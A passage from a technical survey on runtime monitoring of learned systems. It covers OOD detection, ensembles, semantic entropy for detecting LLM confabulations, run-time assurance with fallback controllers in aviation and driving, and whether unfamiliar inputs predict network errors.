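Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more accurate on familiar inputs, but the classifier still becomes overconfident on inputs that are distant enough. With T = 10, the classifier in the table still reaches 99.99% confidence, but at α = 455 instead of 50. With two categories, a temperature also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. Ferreira and colleagues describe ODIN, a method that separates normal from abnormal images better by combining a temperature with small changes to the input.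 Hein and colleagues expect ODIN to miss these distant inputs too, because its first step changes the input to increase confidence.

The other reply is to train the network to be unsure. Hein and colleagues mixed images of noise into the training data and added a penalty to the usual objective:

λ · average of max_c log p_c(z) over noise images z,

where p_c(z) is the softmax share of category c. The penalty is lowest when all categories have equal shares. In a stricter version, the training algorithm first searches for a small change to each noise image that makes the network as confident as possible, then penalises the confidence on the altered image. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

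| Abnormal images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other categories) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

The training helped a lot with house numbers but did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. It did not reduce accuracy, as the network misclassified 8.87% of test images with ordinary training and 8.44% with altered noise. The theorem still holds because the network is still a ReLU network, but the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

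Real photographs make more realistic outliers than noise. Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also applied to density models, trains a classifier to give equal softmax shares to unrelated images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* contrasts this with training on the energy itself, which Liu, Owens and colleagues did by adding two penalties:

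max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for normal images and max(0, m_out − E(x))² for outliers.

If m_in is −20 and m_out is −5, a normal image with an energy of −18 incurs a penalty of 2² = 4, and an outlier with an energy of −8 incurs 3² = 9. Training therefore pushes the two groups apart. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, after the researchers removed any that appeared in CIFAR. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, outlier exposure missed 8.53% of abnormal images and energy training missed 3.32%. These are by far the best results for any of these scores, but they may also be the least representative, because such a large and varied collection probably resembles the test images more than what a car will encounter.

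A different design can remove the problem in theory. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier built from Gaussian bumps around stored points assigns nearly equal probability to every category when an input is far from its data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds a category whose probability overtakes all the others as the input moves away from the training data. Both results concern inputs very far from the training data, so they offer little assurance about unfamiliar objects whose inputs lie closer to that data.

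### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network can be confidently wrong, but several networks may be wrong in different ways. An ensemble consists of networks that the developer trained separately, for example with different designs or from different starting points. All of them process the same input, and the monitor measures how much they disagree. A common measure for K networks is

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ), with H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

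where pₖ is the list of softmax shares from network k and p̄ is their average. H is the entropy again, this time of category shares instead of pixel brightness.

Suppose five networks all give a cyclist 60% and a pedestrian 40%. The average is also 60/40, with an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). Each network's output has the same entropy, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is 0. All five outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. Now suppose three networks give a cyclist 100% and two give a pedestrian 100%. The average is still 60/40, but each network's output has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.67. This pattern suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

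Monte Carlo dropout obtains a similar measure from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Developers normally disable it after training, but this method keeps it on during operation. The system runs the same image through the network several times, with a different set of units switched off each time, and measures the spread of the results. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity. Researchers have combined it with other checks, for example in a monitor for drones making emergency landings.

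The drawback of both methods is that they require a lot of computation. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, the network can keep up with a camera that delivers ten frames a second. Ten runs in a row take 300 milliseconds, and three more frames arrive in that time. Running the copies side by side avoids the delay but needs ten times the hardware. Ferreira and colleagues judge that the available approximations are still either too slow for real-time systems or too unreliable for safety-critical ones, though they expect this to change.

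It is also unclear how well disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs. Far from the data, the networks in an ensemble may each assign high confidence to a different category, and the monitor would detect this. But networks trained on the same examples can also make the same mistake, just as Nalisnick and colleagues' five density models all assigned higher likelihood to the foreign images. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that dropout and ensembles improve confidence on familiar inputs but cannot serve as OOD detectors.

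### Rules for outputs

Some outputs are implausible whatever the network's confidence. A developer can write rules for these, and the rules need no probabilities at all.

Physical limits are the simplest kind of output check. No pedestrian runs faster than about 12 metres a second, so at ten frames a second a pedestrian can move at most about 1.2 metres between frames. If a detected pedestrian jumps four metres, at least one of the two detections is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a monitor by Harper and colleagues that translates clauses of the highway code into logical conditions.

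Consistency checks compare successive frames. Kang and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when a detected object keeps appearing and disappearing. Other monitors learn from data what is consistent. For example, Chen and colleagues' monitor learns how large a box usually is at each place in the image and how an object's label normally changes from frame to frame. On a production line, where objects move in a regular cycle, a monitor can predict where each box should be at each moment and discard detections that don't fit.

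A monitor can also compare the output with a second source. Zhou and colleagues checked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene against the shapes measured by a laser scanner. Ramanagopal and colleagues compared an object detector's results on two similar camera images and treated any difference as a possible missed object. A system with several networks can check them against one another. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Klingner and colleagues that tests whether the edges in the camera image match those in the network's depth map and labelled scene.

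These rules are easy to explain and test, and the cases they flag are useful examples for later training. But they detect inconsistent outputs, and a network's outputs can be consistent and still wrong. If the network misses a pedestrian in every frame, its output doesn't flicker or jump, so the rules raise no alarm. Only another sensor could reveal the error, and a laser scanner that detects an obstacle can't easily distinguish a person from a post.

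### Semantic entropy

A language model's softmax probabilities apply to individual tokens, so they are a poor guide to whether a whole answer is true. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A monitor that measured uncertainty over wordings would then raise a false alarm.

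Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. They want to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that asking again may produce a different one. For example, a model that they asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

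1. The monitor has the model answer the same question several times, ten in the main experiments.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to obtain P(c), rescales these to add up to 1, and computes the semantic entropy −Σ P(c) log P(c).

If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the monitor can use each group's share of the answers instead, which worked about equally well. Suppose that of ten answers, five name G12C, four name G12D and one names G12V. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.94. If all ten had named G12C, it would be 0. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, in both cases.

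The alarm applies to the question and not to a particular answer, since half of the answers in the example are right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple mathematics. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687 and did even worse on kinds of questions that were not in its training data. These models are now old and small. In 2025 tests by Obeso and colleagues, activation probes clearly outperformed semantic entropy on long answers.

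The monitor can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave the exact date and others only the year, so the monitor put them in separate groups and flagged the question even though the model had answered it correctly.

Long texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers split each biography written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the monitor computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. In a test of 150 claims about 21 people, this detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

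### What semantic entropy costs

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the monitor must then group them. If all ten differ, it has to compare 45 pairs in both directions, which takes up to 90 more requests to a language model. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, call this prohibitively expensive in many practical cases.

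Their alternative estimates the entropy from fewer answers. It starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and narrows the range with each new answer. An answer's probability also sets a minimum for the total probability of all answers with the same meaning. If the model's first answer has a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together can have at most 0.1, so the entropy must be low. The monitor stops sampling once its estimate is precise enough, which leaves more samples for difficult questions. On average it matched the original method's AUROC with 59% as many answers, and even one answer gave a useful estimate.

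In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that such a probe needs only a single run of the model, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says the probes retain detection quality. However, the probes need access to the activations, so they lack one of the main advantages of watching the output.

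### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation. Later research has shown how common these errors are.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions to which the model knew the answer. They first selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. Then they asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message in the voice of a child with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy or by either of two scores based on token probabilities. Many questions produced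 confident errors in both of the settings they tried, far more than chance would explain.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for errors that the model repeated in all fifteen was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The low score follows almost from the definition, because fifteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and no correct answer can score lower. Larger models made at least as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones.

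The same paper cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions for which more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of this agreement depended more on the order of the multiple-choice options than on their meaning. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* adds that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which is a problem for this kind of monitor because the leading models now rely on such reasoning.

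In long texts, one fabrication can also make the next harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabricated claims that directly followed it, using four small models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti suggests that once a false statement is in the text, the model can continue from it fluently and with little uncertainty. The study compares fabrications only with each other and not with true claims, so its figures don't give a miss rate.

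A second model can partly solve this problem because it may not make the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested 15 pairs of models on multiple-choice exam questions. In 12 pairs, the probability the second model assigned to the first model's answer was a better indicator of errors than the first model's own uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement between models with variation among one model's answers, and reports that the combination detects errors better than the variation alone. As with an ensemble of image classifiers, this works only if the models fail independently. Models with similar training data may agree on the same wrong answer. On open questions, two models may also disagree when both are right.

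## The case for watching the safety of the whole system

Supporters of watching the whole system argue that an odd input or a wrong output matters only if it leads to danger. For example, if a network misjudges an aircraft's position on the runway for a fraction of a second, the aircraft barely moves before the next estimate arrives. Supporters therefore monitor direct measures of danger, such as the distance to an obstacle, and keep a trusted fallback ready. The limiters on NASA's F-15 were an early example of this approach.

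*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels or activations. A network's good test score therefore doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds that developers cannot trace a learned component's code back to its requirements, so they cannot show that it will never behave unexpectedly. They can still design the rest of the system to prevent harm when it does.

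### Run-time assurance and the switching rule

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted network normally controls the machine and a monitor switches control between the network and a simpler, verified fallback controller. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers don't have to verify the network.

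The switch must happen while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If half a second passes between the decision and the start of braking, the car covers another 10 metres, so the switch must come at least 50 metres before the obstacle. For speed v, delay τ and braking b, the monitor must switch before the distance d falls below

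vτ + v²/2b.

A car travelling at 10 m/s needs only 15 metres to stop, so a fixed limit of 50 metres would stop it far too early. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s can move 2 metres between checks, so the limit must rise from 50 to 52 metres.

A larger margin protects against more errors but interrupts the network more often, sometimes when it was about to brake anyway. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter aircraft reduces such interruptions by waiting until after a human pilot would have acted. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system contains no machine learning, but it is an example of how a monitor can supervise a controller, here the pilot, that nobody can fully verify.

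An aircraft's recovery is too complicated for a formula like the one for braking, so the monitor can simulate it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define a safety margin h(x), which is negative when the state x breaks a limit. If φ(θ, x) is the state that the fallback would reach after θ seconds, the margin during a recovery lasting T seconds is

min h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T.

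The current state is safe if this margin is not negative and the recovery ends in a condition the fallback can maintain, such as level flight. For the car, h is the distance to the obstacle. Braking takes 4 seconds and, from 60 metres away, leaves a margin of 20 metres, or 10 metres with the half-second delay.

Guardrails, a system developed by Singletary and colleagues, gradually blends the pilot's commands with the fallback's as the margin shrinks. They tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and location. Guardrails kept the aircraft within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. These flights are good evidence for the method of intervention, but Guardrails supervised a human pilot rather than a network, and the limits were on quantities that aircraft instruments can measure.

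### Rules in temporal logic

Many dangers depend on how long a condition lasts or what happens next, so a limit on a single value isn't enough. Temporal logic lets engineers write such rules precisely enough for a program to check them during operation. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give this rule for an aircraft that steers itself along the middle of a runway:

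□((tracking on ∧ mode = taxi) → (0 ≤ v ∧ v < 5 m/s)).

The symbol □ means "always", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The formula means that whenever the tracking system is on and the aircraft is taxiing, the aircraft must keep its speed v below 5 m/s and never roll backwards.

Other rules allow brief errors. For example, a rule can require the network's estimate of the heading error to lie within 10 degrees either way, except for lapses shorter than 2 seconds. Another rule can limit these lapses to three in 20 seconds. Persistent or recurring errors then raise an alarm, but a single bad estimate does not, because the steering controller can absorb it.

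### SYSAI and R2U2 on the runway

He and his colleagues got the numbers for their rules from SYSAI, a statistical analysis tool that repeatedly runs the whole system in a flight simulator and learns which starting conditions lead to an unsafe run. Each run takes about three minutes, so many of its next tests are near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where a run gives the most information.

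The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. When He and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 30 feet of the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and starts to the left of the line succeeded more often than starts to the right. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training data, and at 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was clearly visible.

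A second tool, R2U2, checks whether the system follows the resulting rules during operation, typically once or ten times a second. If the system breaks an important rule, R2U2 can trigger a switch to a fallback. For example, the aircraft could use a simple calculation of its position from speed and direction, or stop and contact a remote operator.

Dirt on a camera lens shows how monitoring the safety of the whole system differs from monitoring the input. An input monitor might reject any image with a large dark spot, but analysis with SYSAI showed that a spot did no harm in most parts of the image, while the risk was high near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The runtime monitor locates the dirt, compares its position with a map of these regions and calculates a risk value. It then uses temporal rules to ignore brief obstructions. This should prevent many false alarms, but He and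 colleagues tested the design only in simulation and did not report how often it missed a dangerous spot or raised a false alarm.

In a 2024 extension, He and Schumann gave the system two networks with different weaknesses. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both still steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller compensated for their errors, which supports judging the whole system rather than each output. If the active network stops meeting its requirements, the monitor switches to the other network if that one can take over, and otherwise to the fallback. The switch can phase in the change to avoid a jolt, and further rules prevent it from alternating rapidly between controllers.

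### Predicting danger in unfamiliar conditions

SYSAI can only analyse conditions that engineers thought to simulate. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) wanted a monitor that would keep working in other conditions. They started with a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed the gravity or the pole, the movements often became very unlike those in training, but in many cases the pole stayed safely upright. An OOD detector would have raised an alarm anyway, so they built a monitor that predicts danger instead.

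At each step, a second neural network takes the last five states of the vehicle and predicts the next five. The monitor then computes how far the predicted path stays from breaking a rule. For a rule that requires a distance of more than c from every obstacle, the safety margin is

ρ = (smallest predicted distance to any obstacle) − c.

If the smallest predicted distance is 0.5 metres and c is 0.3 metres, the margin ρ is 0.2 metres. The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ is below an allowance C. With an allowance of 0.25 metres, it raises an alarm here even though the predicted path is safe.

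The monitor sets C from its own past errors, using a method called adaptive conformal prediction. The developer chooses a target failure rate δ, in this case 10%, and C starts as the value that covers 90% of past errors. After each step, the monitor updates the share of errors that it leaves uncovered:

δ_new = δ_old + 0.005 × (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't. One failure lowers the share from 0.1 to 0.0955, which tends to raise C. Each success raises the share by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one failure. In the long run, the allowance therefore fails in about 10% of steps, however the conditions change. That is an average over time and does not cover any particular moment, such as the one before a collision.

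A larger allowance also causes more false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore save the cases that the predictor got badly wrong and train additional predictors on them. The monitor then chooses the predictor that best fits the current conditions.

The researchers tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car used 21 laser range measurements to drive around a corridor 1.5 metres wide, and the researchers removed some of the measurements or added noise to them. In the other, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and was then tested with up to five. The table shows the hardest tests.

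| Test | Monitor | Violations caught | Alarms that were justified | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser measurements missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With allowance and new predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Heavy laser noise | Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | With allowance and new predictors | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
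| Five other vehicles | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With allowance and new predictors | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full monitor caught nearly all violations, but about four in ten of its alarms were false when there were five other vehicles. An alternative method, which assumes conditions change only to a limited degree, caught only 45%, 63% and 77% of violations in the three tests because conditions changed far more than it allows.

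The results are less reassuring for a car that meets a condition for the first time. With five measurements missing, the monitor failed to detect 44% of violations until it had predictors trained on that condition. That training gave runs with a crash four times the weight of runs without one. Developers can produce as many crashes as they want in a simulator, but they can't collect data this way with a real car. Lin and colleagues also tested only the alarm, so the results don't show whether a warning of up to five steps would give a fallback enough time to prevent the collision.

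### A collision-avoidance network in flight

Boeing and Collins Aerospace combined a network with a complete run-time assurance system on a real aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which steers an aircraft around another and back to its route. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and takes eight numbers as input, including both aircraft's speeds and headings. It learned by trial and error over about a million simulated encounters. In operation, the system uses the network to plan a path of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds, which takes less than 60 milliseconds.

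The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues consider the remaining 2% too many for a system without a safety layer. In most of these failures, the two aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. Run-time assurance can't help there, because no fallback could avoid the conflict either.

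Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how the Collins monitor works:

1. When another aircraft comes too close, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a path.
2. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's movement and where each path would take its own aircraft.
3. It assesses whether the paths keep the two aircraft far enough apart.
4. A selector passes either the network's plan or the backup plan to the autopilot.

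The monitor can check a path before the aircraft follows it, which would be much harder if the network moved the control surfaces directly. Collins also demonstrated the system with a moving storm as an extra obstacle and with a deliberately defective network. Another reason for the safety layer is that a formal analysis found the Boeing network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

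The team flew the system on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper, and Cofer's account doesn't give the number of encounters or of switches to the backup. The flights show that such a system can run on a full-size aircraft, but neither account shows how much the monitor improved safety.

Other demonstrations followed the same principle. Assured Autonomy describes a project in which Collins put a monitor around Boeing's taxiing network, simulated a defect in the network and showed the monitor intervening to keep the system safe. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests of drones with a monitor that runs independently of the autopilot and assesses risk in real time.

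### Errors shared by the network and the monitor

Critics object that a safety monitor needs information about where the danger is, and may get it from the network it is supposed to check. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the network's list of objects will not trigger the braking rule, however carefully engineers have verified it.

Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle. When they removed laser measurements, only the controller lost information. The Boeing and Collins system obtained the other aircraft's position from its radio broadcasts, so it did not have to find the aircraft in a camera image.

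Supporters reply that the monitor should have its own reliable data. The design by He and colleagues accepts data from redundant sensors or the pilot, and a car could use a laser scanner. Engineers can also allow for small errors by enlarging the margin. If the measured distance may be wrong by 5 metres, the limit in the braking example rises from 52 to 57 metres. However, no margin helps if the system has missed an obstacle completely.

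Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception networks output the uncertainty of each detection and the conditions under which it is reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions aren't met. The monitor could then treat an uncertain area as a possible obstacle. However, this still requires detecting when the network is wrong or outside its familiar conditions, which are the problems that output and input monitoring face. Watching the whole system therefore works best where independent sensors can measure the danger, and elsewhere it depends on the other kinds of monitor.

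### Fallbacks that are unsafe or missing

A fallback can also create a new danger. Suppose a second car follows the one in the braking example at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second travels 30 metres further before it stops, so it will hit the first unless it was at least 30 metres behind. Ferreira and colleagues warn about emergency braking on motorways for this reason.

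Verifying a fallback also depends on physical assumptions. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5. A switch at 50 metres would then come too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

One reply is to verify the fallback under all relevant conditions, including traffic behind the car and poor grip, and to switch to it earlier when conditions are bad. Another is to provide several fallbacks so the system can slow down or change lanes instead of always stopping. Supporters also point out that a fallback doesn't have to do the network's job. A controller that can only bring an aircraft back to level flight is much easier to verify than one that can fly the whole mission.

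But some systems have no adequate automatic fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, but the plan also includes a human safety pilot who could take control at any time. Testers would try the safety functions with a scripted controller as well as with the network, so that they can check the functions without waiting for the network to make a particular mistake.

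### Tasks without a formal statement of danger

A temporal-logic monitor needs a rule that a computer can check, such as "stay at least 0.3 metres from the wall". "Do not invent a court case" is not such a rule, because the monitor would first have to establish which cases exist. "Drive considerately" is even harder to define. For many tasks in medicine, law or conversation, the system's measurements don't include the harm.

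Zheng and colleagues treat writing specifications as an open research problem. They propose having language models draft rules from documents and other tools check the drafts, for example for contradictions and against the system's observed behaviour. This could save work, but it doesn't ensure that the rules cover every danger. A more modest approach is to monitor the dangers engineers can define. A rule against collisions is useful even if nobody can define good driving, provided the developers don't claim it covers every danger.

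### What aviation standards and guidance require

Aviation authorities are particularly interested in run-time assurance because, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain, several aspects of machine learning are incompatible with existing standards for aircraft software. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* called run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

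The most directly relevant standard is F3269 from ASTM International, a standards organisation. It covers unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", which include neural networks. According to NASA, a working group formed after the US Federal Aviation Administration heard of the agency's work on autonomous safety systems, and ASTM published the first version in October 2017. A revision followed in 2021. He and Schumann describe its main requirements:

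- The system treats the network's output as untrusted, even if the network's inputs are reliable.
- A conventional software monitor, certified separately, checks the network's behaviour throughout the flight.
- If the monitor finds that the network can't be trusted, a switch gives control to an assured fallback, which may have limited abilities.

EASA starts from how developers build and test the network. Under its 2021 guidance, which covers the lowest level of automation, applicants must determine whether they have enough evidence about the network's training and explainability. If they don't, they must add measures to reduce the remaining risk, which can include a runtime monitor with a fallback. In February 2023, EASA published a draft for comment that extends the guidance to the next level of automation. As Torens and colleagues noted in 2025, EASA also expects developers to monitor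 the operational design domain and OOD inputs, so a safety monitor with a fallback doesn't replace input monitoring.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been preparing a standard, AS6983. Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard concentrates on development. Developers define the operational design domain, show that the training data represent it, and verify how the trained network responds to new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of the domain. Cofer lists OOD monitoring and run-time assurance based on F3269 as tools for building trustworthy systems, but neither is a step in the outline. It is unclear whether the committee has since published the standard.

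Cofer expected the first approvals to involve networks whose failure would have little effect, or small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. He judged that complex networks, such as those that process camera images, could not yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions. With these complex networks, it is also hardest for a monitor to get an independent measurement of the danger.

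## Does an unusual input mean a wrong output?

Suppose a network processes 1,000 inputs. It gets 45 of the 900 familiar inputs wrong and 30 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, so an unfamiliar input is six times as likely to cause an error. A perfect OOD detector, which rejects exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs, still catches only 30 of the 75 errors and discards 70 correct answers. The error rate on the remaining inputs falls only from 7.5% to 5%.

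Another monitor could flag 20 errors and 5 correct answers in each group. It would catch 40 of the 75 errors and discard 10 correct answers, which is better than the perfect OOD detector on both counts. It would be a poor OOD detector, however, because it would flag only 25 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers disagree about which of these monitors is better. Some judge a monitor by whether it detects foreign data, others by whether it removes wrong predictions. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting foreign data and detecting wrong predictions as related problems and used the largest softmax probability for both. Much of the later work tested only the detection of foreign data, even when its stated purpose was to prevent errors.

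### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. Two networks trained on the same images share an in-distribution region but differ in their scope, the set of inputs they get right. The dispute is therefore about how to score a monitor. Developers on either side can build one the same way, from normal data alone.

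Errors are also easier to define than unfamiliar inputs, because once someone has labelled an image, they can check whether the network named the right category. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training images, because the space of images has so many dimensions. If only images inside the hull counted as familiar, almost all ordinary test images would be unfamiliar.

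Their experiments used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two networks for each pair, this gave 54 scenarios.

Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. When the unusual images belonged to new categories, every rejection was justified because the network could not be right. But the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, because the network also made errors on ordinary test images. When the unusual images were altered or adversarial, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. These shares depend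 on how many unusual images the test contains. If such images are rarer in operation, errors on ordinary images make up more of the total and the detector misses a larger share.

They then compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, softmax confidence, the energy score, and versions of the last two combined with ReAct, a method that caps unusually high activations. For each pair of monitors, they tested statistically whether one did better across the 54 scenarios. The results depended on whether the target was errors or unusual images. The boxes caught the largest share of errors but not of unusual images, and the benefit of ReAct was clearest when errors were the target. A developer who chose a monitor from OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. The comparison gave every monitor except the boxes its best possible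 threshold, so it shows what the scores could achieve rather than what a developer would get in practice.

The choice of target also affects which examples a monitor should learn from. An OOD detector should learn from all the training images, since they are in-distribution by definition. A monitor meant to catch errors should leave out the images that the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but even a few outliers can enlarge a box considerably. Removing such images takes almost no extra work. When Guérin and colleagues did so, the average share of errors that the boxes caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

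### Runway detection

Three of the same researchers later helped test the question on a more realistic task, the runway detector described at the start. Dario and colleagues presented this work at a conference in Lyon in August 2026. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the operational design domain. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some outside the domain. An output counted as correct only if the predicted box and the true box shared at least 70% of their combined area, with no runway missed or falsely detected.

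Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each kind of threat:

- **The domain monitor** compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed ranges. Besides the limits on distance and roll, the descent angle must lie between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, the sideways angle to the runway and the yaw within 4 and 10 degrees either way, and the pitch between −8 and 0 degrees.
- **The OOD monitor** uses the four image properties of Torens and colleagues and rejects an image if any of them falls in the extreme tails of a curve fitted to the training images.
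- **The out-of-model-scope monitor** draws boxes around the numbers that the network's last layer before the output produced for correct detections in training. It leaves out the wrong detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 images, of which the network got 202 wrong and 798 right. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

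| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| Domain and OOD | 74 | 275 | 21% |
| Domain and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 203 | 27% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 71 | 202 | 26% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

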